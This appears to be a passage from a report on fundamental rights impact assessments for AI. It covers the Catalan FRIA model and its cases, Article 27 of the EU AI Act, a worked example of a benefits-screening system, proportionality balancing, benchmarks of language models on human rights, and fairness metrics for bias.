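Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed one such method over several years. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets out a recent version in a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team. The note advises researchers seeking EU funding for projects that use AI, and it creates no legal duties. But under its checklist, ethics reviewers are to ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. An annex to the note gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the Charter.

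EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and that assessment is supposed to consider all of people's rights. Mantelero found that, in practice, assessors give little attention to rights other than data protection and justify their decisions in data protection terms. An assessor reviewing the screener might check whether the city may use household income data and how long it keeps the data, but not whether applicants can pay their rent.

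In the note's method, the assessor considers four things for each right: how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to repair. The result is one of four levels, not a numeric score. The same four factors appear in a model that Mantelero and a group of data protection officers had developed in Catalonia. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels roughly as follows.

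| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is unlikely | Few of the people concerned | Minor | No real difficulty, such as time spent correcting a record |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Some | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Harm is probable | Most | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health |
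| Very high | Harm is very likely | Nearly all | Serious or even irreversible | Repair is impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

The assessor combines these ratings in pairs, looking up each result in a four-by-four grid. Probability and exposure give the likelihood, gravity and effort give the severity, and likelihood and severity give the level for that right. Mantelero and colleagues chose four levels partly so that an undecided assessor has no middle option to choose.

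They recommend judging likelihood from earlier cases, comparable situations and simulations. For severity, they put more weight on legal analysis, including how courts have treated similar interference with the right. An assessor therefore needs to know some law, and the group says a layperson should not do the assessment.

The number of people affected counts towards severity in the UN test, as scope, but towards likelihood in the Catalan model, as exposure. The assessor measures exposure as the share of people exposed to the system who are affected. Exposure is therefore very high for a system that harms all of its 50 users and low for one that harms 5,000 of its million users. This protects small groups, whose losses would look trivial compared with the whole population. But it can make a harm to thousands of people look minor, which the UN test would not do.

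The method also forbids combining the impacts on different rights into an overall level. Mantelero and colleagues give the example of a system with a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression. These do not average to a medium impact, because the law considers each right on its own and a small harm to one does not make up for a large harm to another.

An assessor may still weigh competing interests, but only after rating the impact on each right. For example, the group considers that AI video surveillance may be proportionate in a high-crime area and unjustified elsewhere, although it intrudes on privacy in both. Weighing interests can make a high impact legally acceptable, but the report must still show that the impact is high. This rule seems sound, because an assessor who rated and weighed at the same time could use a system's benefits to leave an intrusion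 out of the report.

### The Catalan cases

APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, presented the model to the Parliament of Catalonia in January 2025 with four real cases. The cases were a platform that predicts which students will drop out of university, a tool that supports decisions about staff, a cancer treatment system that uses medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. APDCAT later put the number of cases at five.

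The university case shows best how an assessment can change a design. The planned platform would use students' school records, grades and personal circumstances, such as having a job, to estimate each student's risk of dropping out and display it as green, yellow or red. The assessors found four Charter rights at risk: human dignity, private and family life, data protection and non-discrimination. They worried that past discrimination in the data would carry over into the predictions, and that constant monitoring would put pressure on students and change how they saw themselves.

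The team then changed the system so that only tutors would see an individual student's predicted risk. Teachers would see figures for the whole class, so that they would not unconsciously give up on a few weak students. Students would not see their own colour, because the team feared it would cause stress. The team also left out health data on disabilities and special educational needs, and noticed that the system had no data on events such as a death in the family.

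Some of these decisions are debatable. A student who cannot see the prediction is spared the stress but has less chance to point out a mistake in it. The assessors concluded that the platform did not affect the right to education, because it did not restrict anyone's access to a course. Yet Mantelero and colleagues say elsewhere that the platform's benefits for education make its effect on privacy acceptable. They counted education only as a benefit, but a student whose tutor expects them to fail might reasonably think the platform could harm their education too.

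The team also answered "not applicable" to the question about the most important decisions and provisions on the rights concerned. This is a notable gap because the method bases severity largely on case law. Mantelero and colleagues say, however, that they published the cases as the participants wrote them and did not intend them as models of good practice.

The assessment of the cancer system led the team to widen the underlying study, whose data had all come from white patients, according to Ara's newspaper report *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*. A doctor using the original system might have had no warning that it worked less well for other patients.

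Mantelero and colleagues report that experienced people can complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. Each case went through an analysis by the organisation's own specialist, a discussion with an expert on the method, a discussion with the whole working group and a final review. This process is good for catching oversights, but because the participants discussed the ratings together, the cases cannot show whether two teams working separately would choose the same levels.

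### Software and the people who use it

On 7 October 2026, APDCAT released a free program based on the model. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes its six-step workflow. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right four ratings and enters measures to reduce the risk. The program then recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. It runs on the user's computer, in Catalan, Spanish or English.

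The program makes it easier to combine ratings consistently, but it cannot check whether a user was right to call a harm "significant" instead of "serious". APDCAT warns that "the results depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization". A city that had never asked its applicants about rent arrears could still produce a complete report.

Much therefore depends on who enters the ratings. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said that very few people have the right expertise and that an organisation's data protection officer, with some training, is the most suitable person. This is practical because many organisations already employ one. However, these officers may bring to the new task the same habits that led to the data protection assessments Mantelero criticises.

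The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan community of data protection officers, combines a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment in one 64-page document. The data protection assessment takes up about 40 pages and the rights assessment the last five. The rights part is short partly because the group behind the Catalan model wanted to avoid long checklists, but a busy officer may still have little time left when they reach it. Before either assessment, the template begins with a useful question about whether the organisation could get the same results by less intrusive means.

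### Earlier work and the Council of Europe's method

The Catalan model builds on work that Mantelero and Maria Samantha Esposito published in 2021. They studied more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries and found that the authorities already relied on human rights when judging uses of data. From this they developed an assessment method and tried it on examples including a talking doll for children. The Catalan project then had organisations apply the method to their own systems, where an assessor can still change the design.

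The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024. Assessors first analyse the context to see how much scrutiny a system needs. They then consult the people it may affect, rate the possible harms and plan how to reduce them. They consider effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights.

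HUDERIA stays closer to the UN test. Its assessors rate scale, scope and reversibility, though they also rate probability. It makes consultation a separate part of the process, whereas Mantelero and colleagues ask about it in a questionnaire and say it can help with the ratings. HUDERIA's approach to consultation suits the benefits screener better, because only applicants can explain what several weeks without money did to them. The Catalan method is easier to fit into a few meetings.

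An early proposal for HUDERIA, from 2021, included a numerical risk index that added up points for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) criticises that proposal, along with Canadian and Dutch models, and argues for levels expressed in words, with no composite index. The two approaches are still similar, because a grid of such levels also combines separate judgements by a fixed rule. The main practical difference is that ratings like "high" and "medium" are hard to add up across several rights.

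### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these deployers as public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or assess insurance risks. The duty was to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed it to 2 December 2027.

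If the invented city were in the EU, Article 27 would probably cover the screener. The Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and a flag stops an applicant's payment. As long as payment stops before a caseworker looks at the file, the city would have a weak argument that the model only selects files for caseworkers to check.

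The deployer has to describe six things before using the system:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then notify the authority that supervises the market for AI systems, and update the assessment if any of this changes.

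On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, open for comment until 15 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows the structure of the list in Article 27, and a draft notice explains who must carry out an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The Commission invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, which could reveal ambiguous questions before the duty begins.

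Article 27 leaves the difficult judgements to the deployer, because it sets no scale for rating a harm and no level of harm at which the deployer must give up the system. The city could truthfully write that some applicants will wait for their money, that caseworkers will oversee the flags and that people can appeal. That would cover the risk, the oversight and the complaints procedure without establishing whether 600 delayed payments are tolerable or whether anyone ever wins an appeal. A method such as the Catalan one helps because it requires the assessor to rate the harm and justify the rating.

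Consultation is also largely up to the deployer. Recital 96 of the Act, part of its introductory text, says that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. CECU criticises the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the completed template. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns of the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist.

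*Article 27* also allows a deployer to reuse its data protection assessment, either by referring to the relevant sections or by copying them into the FRIA. This saves work where both assessments need the same facts. But if Mantelero is right that data protection assessments neglect other rights, a city that relied heavily on copying would repeat those omissions in its FRIA.

### Three rights and the benefits screener

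Suppose the city uses the Catalan definitions to assess the screener as it worked in its second year. The Catalan grids use colours to show the result of each pair of ratings. The city uses this simple grid of its own for every pair.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
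| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

The assessor arrives at the following ratings.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort to repair | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Very high | Low | High | High | High | High | **High** |
| Non-discrimination | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |
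| Effective remedy | Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Medium | High | **Very high** |

**Social assistance (Article 34 of the Charter).** The harm is that people go without money they are entitled to. This happens 600 times a year, so its probability is very high. Exposure is low because those 600 are about 7 percent of the 8,800 applicants with correct claims. Several weeks without money for food or rent is serious, and a late payment does not cancel the debts people ran up in the meantime.

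The level depends on whom the assessor counts. The 600 are half of the 1,200 flagged applicants, so an assessor who counted only that group and treated half as "most" would raise exposure to high and the level for this right to very high. Counting all applicants fits the method better, because the model screens all of them. A lost flat would also raise the level to very high, by making the gravity very high. The city knows of no such case, but it has not asked whether any occurred.

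**Non-discrimination (Article 21).** The model flags group B at twice the rate of group A. This is discrimination in law unless the city can justify the difference, and the city can point out that wrong claims are also twice as common in group B. The assessor therefore writes that harm "may occur". This is an odd use of the probability scale, because the flag rates are known and the only doubt is about the law. Exposure is medium because the model flags 400 of the 2,000 applicants in group B.

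The assessor has already rated the wait under social assistance, so the gravity here covers only the extra suspicion of group B. Counting the wait again would raise the gravity to high, and therefore the level too. A court ruling that the difference was unjustified would also raise the level to high, because the probability would become very high even though the screener had not changed.

**Effective remedy (Article 47).** All 90 people who appealed with correct claims lost, so probability and exposure are both very high. Gravity is high because the appeal was their only quick way to restart the payment. Article 47 concerns access to a court, and these applicants could still sue, but a court would be unlikely to decide within a few weeks. Repair is of medium difficulty because the money arrives once the investigation is over, but that doesn't undo the stress or the cost of a useless appeal.

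The city then plans two measures and rates the remaining risk. One is to stop a payment only when a caseworker has found a specific reason to doubt the claim. Suppose a trial suggests that this would reduce the number of correct claims delayed from 600 a year to 60. The harm would still occur about once a week and still affect few of the people concerned, so the risk rating for social assistance would stay high, even though 540 more people a year would get their money on time. The city should therefore report the number of people affected beside the risk rating, or its most useful measure will appear to have achieved nothing.

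The other measure is to have appeals officers telephone applicants and check their payslips again, with enough staff to do so within 30 days. Officers last did this in the first year, when half of the people who appealed with correct claims won. If that happened again, the harm would reach "some" of those people instead of nearly all, and the level would fall from very high to high. Non-discrimination would stay at medium, because neither measure changes which applications the model flags.

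The city would only then weigh the remaining harm against its interest in stopping wrong payments. That interest might justify a short delay for a few people whose claims turn out to be correct. It could hardly justify rejecting every second-year appeal without looking at the evidence, because doing so did nothing to separate wrong claims from correct ones.

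## Why human rights protection resists a score

In the four-level method, an assessor rates the screener's effect on each right in words and never adds up the ratings. A city that already scores its accountability out of 10 might ask why it can't score human rights protection the same way. Critics of such scores make five main arguments, none decisive alone.

### Five arguments and their replies

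Courts work out what a right requires case by case, so an assessor often cannot know it in advance. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) discusses a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court held that "born Murderer" did not justify damages, because the magazine gave many people silly descriptions of that kind, but that "cripple" did, because it humiliated a disabled man. A checklist that recorded only whether a text insults someone would give both phrases the same score.

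Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, however, argue in *Human rights in AI impact assessment* that court judgments also make rights clearer, because the extensive and precise case law on each right leaves less room for disputes of the "my ethics against yours" kind. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022), in *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, also consider rights better defined than AI principles. This is convincing for insults, which courts have judged many times, but an assessor will find far fewer judgments about benefits software.

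Some rights, such as those against torture and slavery, are absolute: no benefit can justify a breach. If investigators tortured one applicant, no saving of public money could make up for it, but a weighted average could let the saving offset the torture. A scoring rule can avoid this by failing any system that breaches an absolute right, whatever its other scores. Absolute rights are therefore a stronger reason not to average than not to measure. Somebody would still have to decide how harsh treatment must be to count as inhuman or degrading.

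A breach of one person's rights counts even when the average improves. The city's plan to stop payments only when a caseworker has a specific doubt might cut the number of correct claims delayed from 600 a year to 60, which would improve any sensible score. But each of those 60 people would still have a complaint, and telling them that 540 others were paid on time would not answer it. The city does have to compare numbers when it chooses between two designs, and the number of people affected is also part of the UN test of severity. The score does harm only if officials also use it to answer an individual's complaint.

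Many harms leave no record. Suppose the city installed face recognition cameras in its main square, and a resident who would have joined a protest stayed at home. There would be no arrest, complaint or footage, so the city's files would suggest that it respected freedom of assembly. Researchers could survey residents or compare attendance at protests with and without cameras. They could roughly estimate how much the cameras deterred a group, since the weather and the subject of the protest also affect attendance, but they could not tell which people stayed away because of the cameras. The screener may similarly deter people who need benefits but fear an investigation.

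Finally, responsibility is spread across several parties. States bear most of the formal duties in human rights law, including a duty to make private actors respect rights, while the UN Guiding Principles ask companies to respect rights themselves. In the screener's case, the provider built the model, the city decided to stop payment as soon as the model raises a flag, and the state passed the law that allows this. A single score for "the screener" would not show which party should change something. An assessor could score each party on its own duties, but all three might then score well while applicants suffer. The provider may have assumed that a caseworker would check each flag before payment stopped, the city may have assumed that the model was accurate, and the state may have assumed that appeals worked.

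### Proportionality

A state may limit most rights, but the limit needs a basis in law. Courts in many countries then apply a proportionality test, which usually has four steps, shown here for the city's practice of stopping payment to everyone the model flags.

1. **Legitimate aim.** The city wants to avoid paying wrong claims, which is a proper aim.
2. **Suitability.** The measure has to help achieve the aim. Half of the flagged claims are wrong, so stopping payment does help.
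3. **Necessity.** There must be no equally effective measure that restricts the right less. If the caseworker rule would stop as many wrong payments, the present practice fails here.
4. **Balance.** The benefit has to be important enough to justify the harm to the right.

An assessor can do much of the third step by counting, because that step holds the benefit constant and compares only the harm. The German scholar Bernhard Schlink therefore proposed that courts leave out the fourth step. According to Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, the Canadian Supreme Court has four steps in theory but decides almost everything in the first three. But a milder measure is seldom exactly as effective. If caseworkers would miss even a few wrong claims that the automatic stop catches, the city can say it needs the stop, and somebody still has to weigh the benefit against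 the harm.

### The weight formula

Alexy's weight formula puts numbers on that last step. He grades the interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. He grades the competing interest on the same scale, according to how much it would suffer if the state left the right alone. The full formula is:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right and the bottom line the competing interest. I is the intensity just described. A is abstract weight, or importance apart from the particular case. The right to life, for example, has more abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. R is how reliable the factual assumptions are, with 1 for reliable, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false.

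The measure is unjustified if W is above 1, because the right prevails, and justified if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, balancing does not settle the question and the state has discretion, so the measure can stand.

Suppose the screener triggers an investigation and the city has no equally effective alternative to stopping payment. The applicant's right to social assistance competes with the protection of public money. Suppose also that their abstract weights are equal, so they cancel out. The applicant will certainly lose several weeks' money, so R₁ is 1. An assessor might call the wait moderate (2) and the threat to public money serious (4). The city has never measured how much money the stop saves, so its assumption is only plausible (½). The result is (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a tie, and the city may continue stopping payment.

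Other grades are just as easy to defend.

| | Public money moderate, evidence plausible | Public money moderate, evidence reliable | Public money serious, evidence plausible | Public money serious, evidence reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait moderate** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Wait serious** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The applicant wins in four of the eight cases, and the city may continue in the other four, three of which are ties. If the assessor also placed the right's abstract weight one grade above that of public money, every number would double and the city could continue in only one case.

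The formula is more useful for working backwards. Alexy does this with a judgment that upheld Germany's ban on cannabis. The court called the evidence for the ban only "maintainable", which is worth ½. Even if the threat to public health was serious, the public health side comes to 4 × ½ = 2, so the court cannot have considered the ban more than a moderate interference with liberty. Similarly, if the city keeps the automatic stop on evidence that is only plausible, it has to argue that several weeks without money is at most a moderate hardship. Applicants could challenge that claim directly.

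### Objections to the formula

The US judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". If rights and public interests have no common measure, grading them cannot help. *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023) replies that people can make even Scalia's comparison in extreme cases, since a line from the Earth to the sun is surely longer than a pebble is heavy. Alexy answers that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, which gives them a common point of view. This works when one side is trivial, as when the German court considered health warnings on cigarettes a light burden on tobacco companies compared with a serious danger to health, but it is harder to do for the screener.

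Petersen objects to the arithmetic because light, moderate and serious form an ordinal scale, whereas multiplying and dividing require knowing how many times worse one grade is than another. Without that knowledge, an arbitrary choice of numbers can decide the case. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, responds that a court needs to know only which side is weightier, not by how much, and that Alexy uses numbers only to illustrate a judgement.

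Borowski is right about the simplest version of the formula, which compares only the two intensities, because any set of rising numbers then gives the same winner. But once the formula includes reliability, the choice of numbers can change the winner. The tie above involved a moderate wait, a serious threat to public money and plausible evidence. If the grades are worth 1, 2 and 3, the result is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33, and the applicant wins. If they are worth 1, 3 and 9, it is 3 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.67, and the city wins. Alexy prefers values that multiply at each step because he thinks a right's resistance should grow faster than the interference does, but that does not explain why each step should double the value rather than triple it.

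Petersen describes another proposal, by Christoph Engel, that avoids comparing the two values directly. It asks what share of the possible benefit a measure achieves and what share of the possible harm it causes. The automatic stop catches 600 of 1,200 wrong claims, or 50 percent, and delays 600 of 8,800 correct ones, or 7 percent. This comparison seems to favor the stop because it counts harm across all correct claims. Among the correct claims that the model flags, the stop delays 100 percent. The result therefore depends on which group the assessor counts, and neither harm percentage reflects how bad the wait is. Petersen adds that the method assumes both values are equally important.

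Other critics think that balancing rests on a misunderstanding of what rights are for. *Proportionality* calls balancing "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity", and *Total Freedom* objects that it treats human rights as equal to any other interest. A democratic objection is that elected politicians should decide what kind of society people live in. Petersen replies that politics tends to neglect minorities and favour powerful lobbies, so courts need a way to correct it. People on benefits, for example, may need this protection.

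Borowski holds that balancing settles some cases rationally and leaves others open. Sartor's *Logic of Proportionality* treats such reasoning as quantitative even when nobody uses numbers, which seems right, since judges talk about greater and lesser harms. This supports recording the grades and the reasons for them in an impact assessment, but not reporting the quotient as the system's human rights score.

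### What measuring states has shown

Researchers and officials have much more experience measuring how states treat human rights than how AI systems affect them. In a 2012 guide, the UN human rights office divided indicators into three kinds. Structural indicators cover a state's commitments, such as the treaties it has ratified and the laws it has passed. Process indicators cover what it does to carry them out, such as investigating complaints. Outcome indicators cover how far people enjoy their rights in practice.

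The division works well for AI systems. In the screener's second year, the structural and process indicators for an effective remedy would have looked good, because applicants had a right of appeal and the city decided all 150 appeals on time. The outcome indicator would have looked bad, because none of the 90 people with correct claims won. The city should report the three separately, because their average would look respectable despite that failure.

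Comparing scores over time is harder. Researchers grade states from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, and for decades the average grades for torture, political killing and similar abuses hardly improved. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that the monitors had become stricter. They had better information, looked harder and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse, so a state that behaved better could still get the same grade. Fariss built a statistical model that let the grading standard change over time, and used records of events such as mass killings as a steadier point of comparison. In the model's estimates, respect for these rights had improved.

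That result is disputed. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers and still got the upward trend, which suggests that the decline in mass killings produced it. When they relaxed the model's assumptions, the improvement disappeared. Whatever the true trend, stricter monitoring can clearly hide an improvement.

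The same could happen to the city if it started asking flagged applicants about rent arrears and found 40 cases where earlier reports had none. Its record would look worse in the year it began to take the problem seriously, and a manager whose bonus depended on the score would have a reason not to ask. The city can partly correct for this by keeping a fixed definition alongside the current one, reassessing a sample of old files by the new rules, and recording how much effort it put into finding cases each year, though none of these steps can recover evidence that nobody collected at the time.

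A changing standard can be appropriate, though, because courts sometimes decide that conduct they once tolerated breaches a right. An unchanged score may then correctly show that a state has only kept up with what the law requires, even though people's lives have improved. Publishers have to say whether the score measures conduct against a fixed standard or the one in force at the time.

### Testing language models on human rights

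Since 2025 several research groups have tested what language models write about human rights. Most of the tests use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The results matter if people use a model for legal advice or to help with an assessment, but none of the tests would produce a score for the benefits screener, because it doesn't generate text.

The largest test, *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), put 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chatbots. Two of the researchers wrote the questions and judged the answers. They found conflicts with the Declaration in 10.2 percent of answers from Fanar, a Qatari model, 11.2 percent from ChatGPT, 35.8 percent from Gemini and 42.1 percent from Grok. Fanar gave no usable answer to another 12.5 percent of the questions. The questions were meant to put the models under pressure,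 so these are not rates for ordinary use.

Some of the judgements are open to challenge. One question was whether the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but had not been violent. Grok and Gemini said yes, with judicial oversight, and the researchers marked both answers as misaligned because Article 9 bans detention for expected conduct. But Article 9 bans only arbitrary detention, and in many countries a credible death threat is itself a crime. The marking rules also penalise answers that justify a violation by putting security or efficiency first, so a model might lose marks for weighing such interests as a court does when it applies proportionality.

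Borderline answers were the hardest to classify. Raad and colleagues asked models from the same four developers to sort 711 answers the researchers had called partly aligned. Given identical instructions, ChatGPT put 62.3 percent of them on the misaligned side, while Fanar put 90.8 percent on the aligned side. Human judges have similar difficulties. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), annotators disagreed over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference.

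A single score per model would hide how much its support for limiting human rights varies with the right, the language and the prompt. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 generate 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, translated them into seven other languages, and rated each model's support for the limit from 1 to 5. Models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, which include social security, more readily than limits on civil and political ones. GPT-3.5, an old model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Telling models in English to defend either individual rights or government authority moved their average by 3.1 points, out of a possible 4.

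Two other studies test legal reasoning. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios about the right to water, such as a settlement where the communal taps are often dry. Models had to identify what kind of failure had occurred, find and rank the relevant law, and propose remedies. Three frontier models scored between 51 and 58 percent overall. The remedies part is the least reliable because the researchers set its pass mark using two people's ratings of 40 answers, and their agreement on whether an answer was good enough was barely above chance (0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement).

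*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the facts of recent free expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model correctly predicted 77 to 82 percent of the 22 evaluated outcomes, depending on its instructions, but always answering "violation" would have scored 77 percent. Law students compared the model's reasoning with the court's, and their ratings had almost no relation to whether its prediction was correct.

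The model went through the right legal steps but was often weak on proportionality. In one case, the court accepted that prison staff in Turkey could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies sent to prisoners, but the model missed this practical point. Three other models graded the reasoning and agreed with one another more than with the students, so using several automated graders would not have solved the problem.

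### Is a rough score better than none?

Someone who accepts all these difficulties could still want a score, because a manager who sees a figure for money saved beside three paragraphs about dignity may well act on the figure. Mantelero found that some rights already get little attention in data protection assessments. Officials also want something they can use. When Skoric and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on AI in Dutch public bodies, most complained that general guidance was too hard to put into practice or that scoring systems were too strict. Most of the projects had no clear process for assessing impact.

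This is a good argument for using a rough score as a first filter. A city with 50 AI systems cannot study them all in depth, and a short questionnaire could show which to examine first. If it wrongly marks a harmless system as dangerous, the city loses a few days' work. Marking a dangerous system as harmless is worse. Nonnecke and Dawson warn that a developer who rates its own system has a reason to understate the risk to escape oversight, and that assessments can become "smokescreens" for abuse. The city should therefore also examine a random sample of the low-scoring systems, and should never treat a low score as permission to use a system.

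The argument is weaker once the city has studied a system, because by then it has better numbers than a score. It knows that the screener delayed 600 correct claims and that appeals officers rejected all 90 justified appeals in the second year. A manager can compare these figures with the money saved as easily as they could compare a score of 55 out of 100, and an applicant can check what the figures mean.

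## Choosing a measure of bias

The many published measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same system. The benefits screener treats groups A and B alike by two common measures, but treats group B much worse by two others. Bias means a systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats groups of people. A measure can show the difference, but somebody has to argue that it is unjustified, and whoever chooses the measure has already taken a side in that argument.

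### Four measures of the same screener

For each measure below, the assessor calculates a percentage for each group. The screener is fair by that measure if the two percentages are equal.

| Measure | What the assessor calculates | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applications that the model flags | 800 of 8,000 = 10% | 400 of 2,000 = 20% |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of wrong claims that it flags | 400 of 800 = 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% |
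| Equal false positive rates | Share of correct claims that it flags | 400 of 7,200 = 5.6% | 200 of 1,600 = 12.5% |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 400 of 800 = 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% |

People in different positions will care about different rows. A caseworker opening a file wants to know how likely the flag is to be right, which is the same in both groups. An applicant with a correct claim wants to know the risk of being flagged anyway, which is more than twice as high in group B. Someone who worries about suspicion falling on group B as a whole will look at the flag rates.

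Names for these measures vary between fields. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* uses "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates, and "equalized odds" when the false positive rates must also be equal. The word "opportunity" fits a medical test that leads to treatment better than it fits the screener, where a positive result leads to a person's payment being stopped.

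### Why the measures cannot all agree

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both were correct, but ProPublica had compared false positive rates and Northpointe had compared precision.

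*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings go together. The argument requires only counting. Suppose a group has N applications, and a share p of them (the base rate) are wrong.

1. The group has p × N wrong claims, and the model flags TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate.
2. If a share PPV of all flags are right (PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision), then for each right flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV mistaken ones.
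3. The number of mistaken flags is therefore TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. Dividing by the number of correct claims, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1/9 × 1 × 0.5, or 5.6 percent, and for group B it is 1/4 × 1 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the first term, which depends only on how common wrong claims are. This can happen even if the model is well designed and nobody meant any harm. The COMPAS data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In it, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as having reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable once precision was equal.

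The city can still choose which equality to give up. Suppose it wants to bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's 5.6 percent.

| Group B | Correct claims flagged | Wrong claims flagged | False positive rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 200 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal precision kept | 89 | 89 | 5.6% | 22% | 50% |
| Equal true positive rate kept | 89 | 200 | 5.6% | 50% | 69% |

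Keeping precision equal means missing 111 more wrong claims in group B. Chouldechova found something similar for COMPAS, where matching the false positive rates at equal precision would have meant missing about 70 percent of the black defendants who reoffended. The last row looks better for everybody, but it requires a model that better distinguishes wrong claims from correct ones in group B, which the city may not be able to get. The city could also equalise both error rates by making the model worse for group A, but that would delay another 500 correct claims there and help nobody in group B.

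A related result covers risk scores, before anyone turns them into flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the applications that receive a score of 30 percent, 30 percent really are wrong, in group A and in group B.
- Balance for the negative class. People with correct claims have the same average score in both groups.
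- Balance for the positive class. People with wrong claims have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A score can nearly meet them only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. Even when base rates are equal, a score that meets all three conditions can be useless in practice, because giving every applicant the same score would meet them without helping caseworkers distinguish between applicants.

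The theorem applies no matter how anyone arrives at the scores. If the city scrapped the model and asked caseworkers to estimate the risk themselves, their estimates would also break at least one condition, given base rates of 10 and 20 percent. Since any screener would fail some measure of fairness, an assessor learns little from finding that this one does. It is more useful to find out which measure it fails, by how much, and whom the failure harms.

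### The four-fifths rule

Fairness researchers borrow the four-fifths rule from the hiring guidelines of the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

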